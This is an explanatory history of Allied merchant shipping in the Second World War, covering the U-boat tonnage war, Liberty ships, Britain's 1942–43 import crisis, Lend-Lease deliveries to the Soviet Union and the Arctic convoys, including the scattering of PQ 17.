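American weapons, food and machinery reached Britain by sea, and Germany tried to sink merchant ships faster than the Allies could build them. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarines, or U-boats, called this a tonnage war. He treated all Allied merchant ships as one pool, so that if a U-boat sank an empty freighter off Brazil, the Allies would have to replace it with a ship that could have brought wheat to Liverpool. Dönitz therefore cared little where a ship was or what it carried, and wanted his boats wherever they could sink the most tonnage per day at sea.

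In January 1942, a month after Germany declared war on the United States, U-boats were attacking ships off the American coast. Ships there sailed without convoys, the escorted groups that protected merchant ships elsewhere, and coastal towns left their lights on. Hancock and Gowing report in their chapter *Outline of Shipping* that Germany had only six U-boats equipped for American waters in December 1941, yet 35 ships were sunk there in January. The United States began coastal convoys in May. The U-boats then moved to the waters off West Africa, the South Atlantic and the north-western approaches to Britain.

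### Losses and new ships, 1940 to 1944

A simple sum decides a tonnage war:

next year's fleet = this year's fleet + ships built − ships lost

The commonly cited totals for Allied and neutral ships, rounded to the nearest 100,000 gross register tons, give these results in millions of tons:

| Year | Sunk by U-boats | Lost from all causes | Built | Change in fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 1.2 | −3.2 |
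| 1941 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 2.0 | −2.4 |
| 1942 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 7.2 | −1.1 |
| 1943 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 14.6 | +11.0 |
| 1944 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 13.3 | +11.9 |

U-boats sank about half the tonnage lost in 1940 and 1941 and about three-quarters of it in 1942. Aircraft, mines, surface warships and accidents accounted for the rest. Over the three years the fleet shrank by 6.7 million gross tons, not counting ships that changed sides. At its 1943 rate of growth, the fleet would have needed a little over seven months to recover that tonnage.

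Ship construction overtook losses earlier than the yearly figures show. American shipyards began to replace their own country's losses in May 1942. Construction of dry-cargo ships, which carried everything except liquids in bulk, exceeded losses almost continuously from about the end of July, and tanker construction exceeded losses before the end of the year.

The ocean-going dry-cargo fleet under British control fell from 16.2 million gross tons in November 1941 to just under 14 million in April 1943, and only then began to grow. In mid-1942 Britain controlled about 62 per cent of the dry-cargo tonnage outside enemy hands, but over the next six months it suffered more than 72 per cent of the losses, because its ships sailed the most dangerous routes. Most of the new ships were American, and Britain could use them only if the American government agreed.

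British figures also include a third source of ships, the fleets of countries that Germany had overrun. *War Transport*, a companion chapter to *Outline of Shipping*, covers June 1940 to December 1941, when the British merchant fleet lost about 7 million deadweight tons. (Deadweight tonnage is the weight a ship can carry, including fuel and stores, and for cargo ships it is roughly one and a half times the gross tonnage.) New ships replaced about 30 per cent of the loss, and captured or transferred foreign ships replaced nearly 3 million tons more, so the fleet shrank by about 2 million tons.

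Britain also chartered Norwegian, Dutch and Greek ships. *Merchant Shipping and the Demands of War* (Behrens, 1955) shows that the dry-cargo fleet under British control, including these ships, grew from 18.6 million deadweight tons at the end of 1939 to 22.0 million a year later, despite heavy sinkings. It then fell to 21.3 million in 1941 and 18.8 million in 1942, and recovered to 20.1 million in 1943 and 22.2 million in 1944. Britain could take over the Norwegian and Danish fleets only once, so from 1941 it needed American ships.

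### How delay reduces cargo

Imports fell much faster than the fleet did. Britain controlled more shipping at the end of 1941 than at the end of 1939, but it imported far less, because each ship delivered less in a year. Another sum explains this:

yearly cargo = ships × load per trip × round trips a year

Suppose 100 ships of 10,000 deadweight tons each carry 7,000 tons of cargo to Britain. In *U.S. Merchant Shipping and the British Import Crisis*, Leighton assumes 4.8 round trips a year on the North Atlantic, or one every 76 days. At that rate, the 100 ships deliver 3.36 million tons a year. If they have to sail in convoy, they wait three days at each end for the convoy to assemble, and a detour around the U-boats adds another day. The round trip then takes 83 days, each ship makes 4.4 trips a year, and the fleet delivers 3.08 million tons. Even if no ships are sunk, sailing in convoy reduces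 deliveries by 280,000 tons a year, about as much as losing eight ships would.

In 1942 Britain ran its Atlantic convoys less often so that it could send escorts to the American coast, and accepted the loss of about 30,000 tons of imports a month. On the assumptions above, about eleven ships could have carried that amount.

From November 1940 the British government let ships capable of 13 knots sail alone instead of in convoy, and the following spring it lowered the limit to 12 knots. In March 1941 ministers discussed abolishing convoys altogether, but they judged that the time saved would not justify the extra sinkings. Imports would have risen at once, but the additional losses would have reduced the fleet a little more every month.

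Damage also kept many ships out of service. In February 1941 perhaps 2 million gross tons of British ocean-going shipping lay idle under repair. *War Transport* equates a full year at that level with the sinking of 4 million tons over the year. The figure doubles because ships sunk at an even rate through a year still work for half of it on average. During 1941 the government cut the tonnage under repair in Britain by about a million tons, but largely by sending ships abroad for repair, and the total under repair did not fall.

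Longer routes had the same effect. Behrens calculates that half a million gross tons of shipping could bring Britain about 2.2 million tons of imports a year across the North Atlantic but only 0.8 million from the Indian Ocean, where a round trip took seven and a half months. Keeping an army in Egypt or India therefore reduced Britain's imports of food and raw materials by far more than the number of ships involved would suggest.

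Better packing recovered some of this capacity. One type of three-ton truck took up 1,000 cubic feet of a ship when it travelled on its wheels, but only 503 cubic feet in the best crate of late 1942. By October of that year the War Office was crating more than 90 per cent of its trucks. Drying eggs, boning beef and loading heavy cargo together with bulky cargo also saved space.

### Ocean and Liberty ships

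British shipyards could not replace the losses. At the end of 1940 their programme called for just under 2 million deadweight tons of merchant ships a year, and they were not yet achieving it. The fleet lost about 5 million deadweight tons in 1941. Merchant shipbuilders also competed with the navy for skilled workers, and repairing damaged ships required many of the same workers.

In late autumn 1940 the Admiralty ordered sixty merchant ships from a group that included Todd Shipyards and Henry Kaiser, an American contractor better known for building dams. *Lend-Lease*, another chapter by Hancock and Gowing, credits the contract with starting the expansion of Kaiser's shipbuilding business. Britain placed the order before Lend-Lease and had to pay in dollars. As at Packard, a British order helped to create an American industry that later produced mainly for the American government.

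The group built new yards at Richmond, California, and South Portland, Maine. Each yard built thirty of the ships, all with names beginning with *Ocean*. The design came from Sunderland, in north-east England, and was deliberately old-fashioned. It was a plain cargo ship of about 10,000 deadweight tons, with a piston steam engine and a speed of about 11 knots. Faster ships needed turbines and precisely cut gears, which the navies wanted for their own vessels.

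The US Maritime Commission adapted the design for mass production as the Liberty ship, which burned oil instead of coal and used welding in place of many of the rivets. American yards built about 2,700 of them. The first, the *Patrick Henry*, took about eight months from keel laying to delivery at the end of 1941. By 1943 the average was about six weeks.

Much of the gain came from moving work off the slipway, the sloping berth where a ship is built. Workers welded large sections of hull elsewhere in the yard and cranes lifted them into place, so each slipway could launch many more ships in a year. New workers could also learn one kind of weld much sooner than the whole shipbuilding trade. In November 1942 a Kaiser yard launched the *Robert E. Peary* less than five days after laying its keel, but this was a publicity exercise that relied on unusually thorough preparation. Even ordinary building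 times exclude the work yards did on the sections before laying the keel.

American yards completed 19.2 million deadweight tons of merchant ships in 1943, the equivalent of almost five Liberty ships a day. Liberty ships were slow, so they made fewer trips and depended on convoys. But the Allies had so few ships in 1942 that a slow one available within months was more useful than a fast one a year later.

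### The British import crisis of 1942–43

Britain's dry-cargo imports fell from more than 50 million tons a year before the war to 42 million in 1940, 31 million in 1941 and 23 million in 1942. In June 1942 a British committee on shipping expected Britain to import 33 million tons and consume 41.4 million over the eighteen months from January 1942, leaving a gap of 8.4 million. The War Cabinet was prepared to take about 4 million tons from stocks and to save less than 1.5 million through economies. It looked to American ships for the remaining 3 million or so.

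In November Oliver Lyttelton, now Minister of Production, asked Washington for enough shipping to bring British imports up to 27 million tons in 1943. He wanted 2.5 million deadweight tons of shipping in use throughout the year, which the British expected to carry about 7 million tons of cargo. Roosevelt agreed in a letter to Churchill on 30 November. He estimated the extra need at an average of "nearly 300,000 tons each month of carrying capacity".

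Roosevelt's phrase could mean very different amounts of cargo. If each month the United States added ships able to carry 300,000 tons of cargo and left them all in British service, the January ships would work for twelve months, the February ships for eleven, and so on. The average capacity in service over the year would be 1.95 million tons, which at 4.8 round trips a year would deliver 9.36 million tons. If Roosevelt meant ships totalling 300,000 deadweight tons, and cargo made up 60 per cent of that weight, they would deliver 5.6 million tons.

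General Brehon Somervell, who ran supply for the US Army, read the promise in a third way. He thought each month's ships would make only one voyage for Britain, which Leighton puts at about 2.5 million tons of imports at most. At the Casablanca conference in January 1943, Somervell used this low figure to plan American troop movements. He also counted on borrowing British cargo ships that Lord Leathers, the British shipping minister, had offered only if Britain had a surplus. The two assumptions left a gap of more than 6 million tons between American and British plans, which neither side noticed for several weeks. The War Shipping Administration, which controlled American merchant ships, was working out the details of the promise with the British, but none of its officials were at the conference.

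In the same month the agency insisted that Roosevelt's figure was an estimate of need, not a commitment. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, complained in March that the agency had hedged the promise with eight provisos. *Conflict over Convoys* finds only seven in the cable he was probably describing, and notes that Behrens wrongly attributed the eight to Roosevelt's own letter. Roosevelt attached some conditions himself, but his officials added to Britain's uncertainty.

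American ships brought 366,000 tons of dry cargo to Britain in the first quarter of 1943, about a fifth of an even quarterly share of 7 million tons (1.75 million). Roosevelt had warned that deliveries would start slowly because of the fighting in North Africa. The figure also excludes other American help. In 1942 American ships had taken over work on other routes, which freed British ships that could bring in 5 to 6 million tons. Britain helped too, lending 682,000 deadweight tons of shipping between October 1942 and mid-April 1943 to carry American cargo from Britain to North Africa, more than twice what it borrowed on that route.

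In January 1943, without waiting for the Americans, Churchill moved 52 of the 92 monthly sailings to the Indian Ocean onto Atlantic routes. Behrens's comparison implies that the same ships could bring home much more on those routes. But the ships had also carried food to India and other countries around the Indian Ocean, and Leighton concludes that their removal contributed to the famine in Bengal later that year.

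### Roosevelt's decision and the defeat of the U-boats

In March 1943 Anthony Eden, the British Foreign Secretary, went to Washington to ask for a firm settlement on shipping for British imports. Britain also wanted American ships to support its forces in the Mediterranean and India. American planners calculated that meeting all these requests could mean 600,000 fewer American soldiers overseas that year. General Charles Gross, Somervell's transport chief, thought Britain could manage with much less, and Admiral Ernest King, the head of the US Navy, questioned whether British imports should come first.

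Roosevelt settled the matter on 29 March, without his military chiefs present, by confirming that American ships would carry 7 million tons of British imports. Lewis Douglas of the War Shipping Administration had told him that the armed services usually asked for more shipping than they needed, and that the United States could support both the imports and the planned campaigns. Douglas was largely right about the army, which that spring sometimes sent ships out partly empty or returned them for lack of cargo.

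In May Roosevelt ordered the transfer of 15 to 20 ships a month to the British flag for ten months. The United States was short of crews, while Britain had trained seamen without ships. The United States kept ownership and chartered the ships to Britain for the duration of the war, so Britain could now plan voyages without negotiating for each one.

In March 1943 U-boats made some of their most successful attacks, many of them in a gap several hundred miles wide in the middle of the Atlantic that Allied aircraft could not reach. Long-range bombers then closed the gap. Aircraft and escorts also had radar that the U-boats could not detect, based on the magnetron that Britain had shared with the United States in 1940. The proportion of U-boats at sea that the Allies sank rose from about 13 per cent to as much as 50 per cent. Merchant losses in April were less than half those of March, and late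 in May Dönitz withdrew most of his boats from the North Atlantic convoy routes.

British imports rose from 4.5 million tons in the first quarter of 1943 to 7.2 million in the second. They totalled nearly 26.5 million tons for the year, and stocks rose by 2.5 million tons, partly because of a very good harvest. *Outline of Shipping* suggests that Britain had been further from disaster than its government believed. Officials had forecast that Britain would use 27.5 million tons of imported food and raw materials in 1942, but it used 24.7 million. They had probably also set the minimum for food stocks too high, although the margin for raw materials may have been narrower. Ministers could not know this in January 1943, when imports were the lowest of the war and the promised American ships had hardly begun to arrive.

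## Promises and deliveries to the Soviet Union

In the supply protocols, the Western Allies promised the Soviet Union fixed quantities of supplies, which competed with British imports for ships. Coakley's *The Persian Corridor as a Route for Aid to the USSR*, part of the US Army's official history, notes that the United States made no other Lend-Lease commitment of this kind.

### How a protocol worked

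Averell Harriman for the United States, Lord Beaverbrook for Britain and Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, signed the First Protocol in Moscow on 1 October 1941. The United States was still neutral, and the Soviet Union became eligible for Lend-Lease only five weeks later. The protocol ran for nine months, to the end of June 1942. Three more followed, each running from July to June, and Canada joined the last two.

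A Soviet Purchasing Commission, set up in the United States in February 1942, arranged individual purchases with American departments. From October 1942, a committee under Harry Hopkins set American policy on Soviet aid and coordinated the shipping.

The governments sent goods before signing the protocols that covered them. They signed the Second Protocol in October 1942, three months after it took effect. In September 1944, more than two months into the year the Fourth Protocol covered, a draft agreement in State Department files (1944) described that protocol as still under negotiation.

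Each protocol had a clause that excused the suppliers if the war prevented delivery. Coakley judges that, in practice, the clause released them only if the Soviet government agreed. Soviet officials pressed for everything on the lists, and then for larger quantities and newer weapons.

The suppliers promised to make goods available, which could happen long before the Soviet Union received them. The American government counted an aircraft toward its promise when it left the factory. It recorded delivery separately, when Soviet pilots took over the aircraft in Alaska or Iran, or when a ship carrying it reached north Russia.

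Steel also moved slowly from production to export. According to a Foreign Economic Administration status report in the papers of the Treasury Department (1944), American mills had made 2.04 million short tons of steel for the Soviet Union by the end of May 1944, but only 1.61 million had left the country. Another 235,000 tons were awaiting export, and the government had released 191,000 tons to other users.

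According to figures kept by Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet commissar for foreign trade, and published by the Wilson Center, the United States had shipped about 8.5 million tons under Lend-Lease by 1 May 1944. Of this, 87 per cent had reached the Soviet Union, 2 per cent was in Iran, 6 per cent was on its way and 5 per cent had been sunk.

### The first winter

The United States fell behind on its deliveries under the First Protocol from the start, and German attacks caused little of the shortfall. By the end of March 1942, only one of the 110 ships that had sailed for north Russia had been lost.

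American factories were not yet making enough weapons, so any tank or aircraft for the Soviet Union meant one fewer for an American army in training or a British army fighting in the Middle East. Even goods that were ready took months to arrive. Fifty-nine P-40 fighters left American ports in September 1941 and reached north Russia in November and December.

The stoppage after Pearl Harbor lasted only days, but cargo ships were then scarce until spring because the American forces needed them to reinforce the Pacific and the British Isles. Drent (2017), in *The Trans-Pacific Lend-Lease Shuttle to the Russian Far East 1941-46*, counts 37 ships from the American west coast to Vladivostok and 37 from the east coast to north Russia in the first six months of shipments. In April 1942 alone, 63 ships left American ports for north Russia.

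Trucks and bombers were delayed further. The Soviet government wanted them sent through Iran, and in January 1942 the Allies set a target of 2,000 trucks and 100 bombers a month by that route. American contractors were to assemble both near the Persian Gulf from parts shipped there. But the contractors and their equipment were waiting on American docks for ships, and the assembly plants did not open until April.

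By then the United States had found the goods and the ships, and it tried to make up the deficit. American officials were loading cargoes expecting 107 ships to sail in the northern convoys in May. But German attacks off Norway were growing heavier, and Britain, which provided the escorts, decided in late April that it could protect only three convoys of 25 to 35 ships every two months. Many ships that had left in April got no further than Iceland, and dockers unloaded some of their cargoes in British ports. The United States could no longer meet the First Protocol on time.

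### From shortfall to surplus

Roosevelt nevertheless offered about three times as much under the Second Protocol as had arrived under the First. His shipping officials assumed that the northern route could carry a little over 3 million short tons in the year and Iran another million. They based the northern figure on convoys that Britain had yet to get through, and the Iranian figure on ports and railways that could not yet handle the cargo.

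The table gives the results in millions of long tons:

| Protocol | Period | Promised | Shipped | Fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | October 1941 – June 1942 | – | 1.6 | About 75% |
| Second | July 1942 – June 1943 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 73% |
| Third | July 1943 – June 1944 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 129% |
| Fourth | July 1944 – June 1945 | – | 7.1 | 95% by 8 May 1945 |

Almost three-quarters of the tonnage was shipped after June 1943. The tonnages for the Second and Third Protocols come from the status report, which includes an estimate for June 1944. Those for the First and Fourth are approximate. The figure for the First is the report's running total of 9.8 million tons minus the later shipments. The figure for the Fourth is a final total of 17.5 million tons minus the first three figures, so it includes cargo that sailed after June 1945. The percentages for the First and Fourth are Coakley's.

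The surplus under the Third Protocol came almost entirely from ships sailing to Iran and north Russia. Between July 1943 and May 1944, they carried 58 per cent more than the protocol required, while shipments across the Pacific exceeded their target by only 2 per cent. The busiest months were November, December and January, when convoys to north Russia were running again. But even in May 1944, when no convoys sailed to north Russia, total shipments were 52 per cent above the promised monthly rate.

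The Third Protocol was also easier to fulfil. It required only 13 per cent more tonnage than the Second, while the Allies built twice as much merchant shipping in 1943 as in 1942.

### From weapons to food, metals and trucks

In October 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad, Stalin offered to save shipping by accepting fewer war materials overall from the Allies in exchange for more fighter aircraft, trucks, aluminium, explosives and grain.

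*The Soviet Economy and Relations with the United States and Britain, 1941-1945* (Harrison, 1993) measures American deliveries in dollars. Industrial goods, motor vehicles and fuel made up 34 per cent of deliveries in 1941–42, 44 per cent in 1943, 54 per cent in 1944 and 58 per cent in the first half of 1945. These shares exclude food.

Food was the largest item by weight in the first eleven months of the Third Protocol, at 31 per cent of shipments. Metals made up 17 per cent, trucks and other vehicles 11 per cent, petroleum products 10 per cent, and machinery and chemicals 8 per cent each.

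The United States kept sending weapons, including 390 fighters, 154 bombers and 215 medium tanks in March 1944. Tonnage figures understate weapons deliveries because many of the aircraft did not travel by ship. Starting in October 1942, Soviet pilots flew 7,925 American aircraft from Alaska to Siberia, more than half of the aircraft the United States supplied.

Estimates of the food share differ widely. The historian Richard Overy, whom Drent quotes, puts food at almost half of the supplies by weight. Half of the 17.5 million tons sent would be almost 9 million, but the National WWII Museum's *Lend-Lease to the Eastern Front* gives about 4.4 million, or a quarter of the total. The lower figure is more likely, because food was well under half of shipments even in 1943–44.

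Railway equipment came late. From mid-1943 the United States shipped about 1,900 steam locomotives, 66 diesels and 11,000 flatcars, as well as rails. Almost 60 per cent of the locomotives and wagons crossed the Pacific on the decks of freighters, and heavy seas occasionally swept some overboard.

### British and Canadian deliveries

Britain started sending supplies before the First Protocol was signed in Moscow. It offered the Soviet Union a loan of £10 million on 16 August 1941, and its first convoy reached north Russia on 31 August. Under the protocol, Britain and the United States took on roughly equal obligations, even though Britain had the smaller economy and was already short of weapons. Britain also escorted the northern convoys.

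The United States supplied most of the goods under the Second Protocol. In the first eleven months of the Third Protocol, British and Canadian goods made up 282,000 tons, or 5 per cent, of what left North American ports. This figure understates Britain's contribution because it omits goods loaded in Britain.

Britain also met some of its promises with American goods. In May 1944, 32 of the 350 American aircraft that left for the Soviet Union counted towards the British commitment. Mikoyan likewise listed 239,000 tons of cargo from the United States as British deliveries.

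Canadian aid was smaller and later. The first ship carrying it left Vancouver in August 1943, under Mutual Aid, Canada's equivalent of Lend-Lease.

Some totals that appear to count only American supplies probably include British and Canadian supplies too. For example, the National WWII Museum gives a total of 13,000 tanks, while the U.S. Government listed about 7,000 up to June 1945. British and Canadian tanks would explain much of the difference.

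### Tonnage by route

The 17.5 million long tons travelled by five sea routes:

| Route | Share | Million long tons |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific to the Soviet Far East | 47% | 8.2 |
| Persian Gulf and Iran | 24% | 4.2 |
| Arctic convoys to north Russia | 23% | 4.0 |
| Black Sea | About 4% | 0.7 |
| Pacific to the Siberian Arctic coast | About 3% | 0.5 |

Harrison gives the first three shares. The last two come from comparing Harrison's shares with Drent's figures, which combine the Soviet Far East and Siberia at 49.6 per cent and leave about 4 per cent for the Black Sea. The Black Sea route opened only in the last months of the war. According to a British report in the Qatar Digital Library, only occasional ships from India and Ceylon were expected to bring aid for the Soviet Union to the Persian Gulf from March 1945.

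About 4.2 million tons of American supplies for the Soviet Union arrived through the Persian Gulf ports that served the Iran route, or 24 per cent of the 17.5 million tons of American aid to the country. The widely repeated figure of 45 per cent, or 7.9 million tons, is too high because it includes cargo for British forces and Iranian civilians. Allied ships unloaded about 7.9 million long tons at those ports for all purposes.

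British officials also claimed a high share for Iran during the war, estimating that nearly half of all Allied aid had gone through Iran and Iraq. The British Official Wireless news report *Over 7,500,000 Tons* relayed this estimate in August 1944. The officials counted 3.75 million tons by that route, and the report's total of 7.5 million tons was inferred from their estimate. But the American status report already showed 9.8 million tons shipped from North America by the end of May, and even the British count is less than 40 per cent of that total.

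### Past Japan under the Soviet flag

The Second Protocol left the Pacific out of its calculations, but the Pacific became the main route. American and British ships could not use it after Pearl Harbor, because the way to Vladivostok ran through Japanese waters. Soviet ships could, because the Soviet Union and Japan had signed a neutrality pact in April 1941 and neither wanted to fight the other while it was at war elsewhere. They kept sailing despite Japanese protests about the shipments and German complaints that Japan allowed them.

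At first the Soviet Union did not have enough ships for the Pacific route. The United States began transferring old freighters to Soviet crews in July 1942 and handed over 34 freighters and tankers by the end of the year. In 1943 it began adding new Liberty ships, which eventually numbered 41, including three tankers. It transferred 117 ships in all. By June 1944 former American ships made up 68 per cent of the Soviet vessels on the route. Cargo on the route rose from 1.9 million long tons in 1943 to 2.7 million in 1944.

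In the summer of 1942, as Coakley explains, American officials hesitated to give the Soviet Union ships permanently because ships were scarce in every ocean. They also thought that the Soviet Union mainly needed weapons, which they did not dare send past Japan. In October, Stalin addressed the second objection by asking for 20 to 30 ships to carry trucks, grain and metals to Vladivostok, since these cargoes were less likely to provoke Japan.

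The route needed no naval escort, so its capacity did not depend on how many warships Britain could spare. But it was slow. A round voyage took about 90 days in summer and 115 in winter, so a ship could make three or four trips a year, and the cargo then had to travel 9,300 kilometres by rail to European Russia. From mid-January to late March, ice usually closed La Pérouse Strait, between Japan and Sakhalin, to ships without an icebreaker. Ships could instead unload at Petropavlovsk on the Kamchatka peninsula, where Soviet soldiers built new piers with American cranes and concrete. Smaller vessels later took much of this cargo on to Vladivostok.

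Japanese patrols challenged 178 Soviet ships during the war and held a few for months. One boarding party pushed long rods into a cargo of grain, apparently looking for weapons underneath. An American submarine sank two Soviet freighters south of Japan in February 1943.

From August 1943 the ships also carried tanks, shells and anti-aircraft guns. At first this cargo went through the shallow Tartary Strait, between Sakhalin and the mainland, where Japan could not interfere.

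The Pacific route carried a larger share of American shipments to the Soviet Union by weight than by value. In March 1944, shipments to the eastern Soviet Union made up $81 million of the $260 million in American exports to the country, or 31 per cent.

### Few questions and few conditions

Britain had to justify its requests for American weapons, but Roosevelt exempted the Soviet Union from this requirement and asked for nothing specific in return. On the American west coast, Soviet officials decided which supplies went into each ship.

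American officials had considered attaching conditions to the aid, and Harrison lists possible demands for military and economic information and for limits on Soviet conduct in eastern Europe. Roosevelt rejected conditions because he thought they would hinder efforts to help the Soviet army fight Germany. American and British leaders agreed that they could not invade western Europe unless the Soviet army kept most of the German army occupied. In July 1942, with German forces advancing towards the Caucasus, Roosevelt told his advisers that promises to the Soviet Union "must be carried out in good faith".

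The Soviet government had expected harder terms than it received. In late summer 1941 it preferred an ordinary loan to Lend-Lease, perhaps because it feared political conditions. It agreed to Lend-Lease only after the German threat to Leningrad and Moscow became clear.

The aid carried some formal conditions. The Lend-Lease Act restricted the goods to war use, and in the master agreement of June 1942 the Soviet Union promised to work towards freer trade after the war. But without evidence of need, American officials could not easily tell which requests were for the war. Harrison notes that the deliveries of 1944–45 included a good deal of industrial equipment that Soviet factories would not install until after the fighting ended. American opposition to unconditional aid grew in 1943 and 1944 but did not immediately change the policy.

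## The Arctic convoys and the suspension of sailings

Goods for north Russia arrived only if the Royal Navy could escort them past German-occupied Norway. Convoys sailed from Iceland or, later, Scotland past Jan Mayen and Bear Island to Murmansk or Arkhangelsk. The voyage covered 1,400 to 2,000 nautical miles and usually took ten days to two weeks. *The Destruction of Convoy PQ17* (Vego, 2016) puts the route around Africa to the Persian Gulf at 14,500 miles and 76 days. The Soviet government insisted on the northern route because it delivered weapons sooner and closer to the front.

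### Ice, daylight and German bases

From December to early June the pack ice usually reached Bear Island or beyond, and ships had to keep south of it. In March and April 1942 this took convoys within about 250 miles of the Norwegian coast. Winter convoys sailed close to Norway in the dark, but spring was especially dangerous because the days grew longer before the ice retreated. In summer, convoys could pass north of Bear Island, further from German airfields, but they sailed in constant daylight. At Murmansk the sun did not set between 22 May and 22 July.

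Ice closed Arkhangelsk in winter, while Murmansk stayed open. Soviet officials claimed that Arkhangelsk could unload 300,000 long tons, presumably per month. British and American technicians inspected its ten berths and estimated 90,000. They gave the same estimate for the eight berths at Murmansk. By late June 1942 German bombing had put Murmansk out of action.

Germany hardly interfered with the convoys in 1941. But Hitler expected a British landing in Norway, and in January 1942 he sent the new battleship *Tirpitz* to Trondheim. Other large warships followed, and by early June the German air force had 264 aircraft in the north, including 103 bombers and 42 torpedo bombers.

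### Losses per sailing

Between August 1941 and May 1945, about 1,400 merchant ships sailed in 78 Arctic convoys, counting both directions. The convoys lost 16 British warships and 85 merchant ships, or about 6 merchant ships for every 100 one-way voyages.

More complete lists show 1,526 sailings and 87 merchant ships lost. Loaded ships bound for Russia were lost on 58 of 811 sailings (7.2 per cent), and ships coming home on 29 of 715 (4.1 per cent). At those rates, a ship had an 11 per cent chance of being sunk on a round voyage and an even chance of surviving six.

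These averages hide one very bad year. The table covers outward convoys only:

| Year | Ships sailed | Ships lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 64 | 0 | 0% |
| 1942 | 256 | 53 | 21% |
| 1943 | 112 | 0 | 0% |
| 1944 | 284 | 3 | 1% |
| 1945 | 95 | 1 | 1% |

The 1942 figure is the sum of losses from individual convoys. The later figures come from Vego and seem to cover only ships bound for Russia. Together they total 57, one fewer than the usual 58.

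Vego attributes the improvement to the decision to sail only in the dark months. This cannot be the whole explanation, because convoys also sailed in August and September 1944. By then small aircraft carriers accompanied them, and the British had sunk the battleship *Scharnhorst*, which had tried to attack a convoy in December 1943.

### PQ 17

Several British admirals wanted to stop the convoys in the summer of 1942. In May Admiral Sir Dudley Pound, the professional head of the Royal Navy, told Admiral King that they were "a most unsound operation". But cargo for the Soviet Union was piling up in British and American ports, and Roosevelt pressed Churchill to keep sending it.

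ibiblio's *Home Waters and the Arctic*, a chapter of the British official naval history, describes the argument over the next convoy, PQ 17. Admiral Sir John Tovey, who commanded the Home Fleet, thought the convoy too large and its escort too weak, and wanted to send it in two parts. Pound insisted on sailing it whole. He also mentioned that the Admiralty, the navy's headquarters in London, might order the ships to scatter if they were in great danger. This shocked Tovey, because experience had shown that ships in a convoy protected one another and that single ships were easy targets.

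PQ 17 left Iceland on 27 June with 36 merchant ships, two of which soon turned back. Six destroyers and several smaller warships escorted it. Four cruisers under Rear-Admiral Louis Hamilton stayed near the convoy, while Tovey's battleships and aircraft carrier remained further west. The Admiralty would not risk its largest ships east of Bear Island, so it relied on submarines to stop the *Tirpitz* there.

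By the evening of 4 July the convoy had passed Bear Island and lost three ships to air attack. The Admiralty knew that the *Tirpitz* had left Trondheim by the previous afternoon. An aircraft accident had interrupted air patrols off Norway for six hours on 4 July. At about 8.30 p.m. the Admiralty knew that she had reached Altenfjord, in the far north of Norway, but it could not be certain that she was still there. If she had sailed again, she could attack the convoy at any time after 2 a.m.

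British codebreakers were reading the signals of German ships in these waters. Norman Denning, an intelligence officer, told Pound that his sources would have shown if the *Tirpitz* had sailed or was about to, but Denning could not prove that she was in harbour.

Pound had to weigh two dangers. If the ships stayed together, the *Tirpitz* might destroy the convoy, its escort and the cruisers. If they separated, aircraft and U-boats could pick them off over the remaining 800 miles. He thought the *Tirpitz* the greater danger, and the Admiralty sent three orders:

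- 9.11 p.m.: the cruisers are to withdraw westward at high speed.
- 9.23 p.m.: the convoy is to disperse because of the threat from surface ships.
- 9.36 p.m.: the convoy is to scatter.

The Admiralty wanted the cruisers to hurry because U-boats were gathering on their route, and its third signal only corrected a technical term in the second. But Hamilton and Commander Jack Broome, who led the destroyers, concluded that the *Tirpitz* was about to appear. Broome took his destroyers to join the cruisers for the battle he expected, and they all steamed west. He assumed someone would order him back once the danger had passed, but nobody did.

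The *Tirpitz* was still at anchor. Hitler had forbidden her to attack until German forces had found the British aircraft carriers, and he did not let her sail until the morning of 5 July. She turned back that evening after about ten hours at sea, without reaching any of the merchant ships.

German aircraft and U-boats were already destroying convoy PQ 17 without help from the battleship *Tirpitz*. They sank 12 ships on 5 July alone, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *PQ 17*. A small trawler, commanded by a man who had been a barrister before the war, led three merchant ships into the pack ice. Their crews painted the ships white and waited there for almost two days, and all three eventually reached Arkhangelsk.

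The Germans sank 23 of the 36 merchant ships and one of three rescue ships, and lost five aircraft. (Vego counts 22 merchant ships.) Eleven merchant ships reached Russia. The official history gives the fate of their cargo:

| Cargo | Delivered | Lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 896 | 3,350 | 79% |
| Tanks | 164 | 430 | 72% |
| Aircraft | 87 | 210 | 71% |
| Other cargo (tons) | 57,176 | 99,316 | 63% |

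Pound could not have known about Hitler's restrictions. But the official history on ibiblio criticises the Admiralty for sending a flat order without explaining how little it knew. If the Admiralty had given Hamilton and Broome its reasons and let them decide, they would have kept the convoy together. There was also evidence that the *Tirpitz* might not attack. German heavy ships had repeatedly avoided well-escorted convoys, and Tovey had always doubted that the Germans would risk her against destroyers armed with torpedoes.

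### The four suspensions

The British government suspended the convoys after PQ 17 and again on three later occasions. The gaps below run from the departure of one outward convoy to the departure of the next:

| Last convoy | Next convoy | Gap | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June 1942 (PQ 17) | 2 September 1942 (PQ 18) | 67 days | PQ 17's losses, daylight, the *Tirpitz* |
| 2 September 1942 (PQ 18) | 15 December 1942 | 104 days | Escorts needed for the North African landings |
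| 15 February 1943 | 15 November 1943 | 273 days | German ships in Norway, daylight, escorts needed in the Atlantic and Mediterranean |
| 27 March 1944 | 15 August 1944 | 141 days | Escorts needed for the Normandy landings, daylight |

Churchill explained the first suspension in a telegram to Stalin, which Churchill Archives Centre dates to 14 July 1942 and their published correspondence lists as received on 18 July. He wrote that another convoy in perpetual daylight would be "a dead loss to the common cause". He argued that if Britain lost even one or two of its best ships in the Barents Sea, it could lose control of the Atlantic. That would endanger its food supply and the American troop convoys needed to invade western Europe. He offered to send some of the waiting cargo to the Persian Gulf instead.

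Stalin replied on 23 July that his naval experts found these arguments untenable and the order to scatter inexplicable. He wrote that no major task in war was possible without losses, and that the Soviet Union was suffering far greater ones. He added that deliveries through Iran could not replace those by the northern route.

Eight days after Stalin protested against the suspension, Churchill told him that Britain was preparing a convoy of 40 ships for early September. He warned that fewer than a third of them might arrive unless aircraft kept the German warships away. Stalin's protest may have contributed to the decision to resume sailings, but the Arctic nights were also growing longer by September, which gave convoys more cover.

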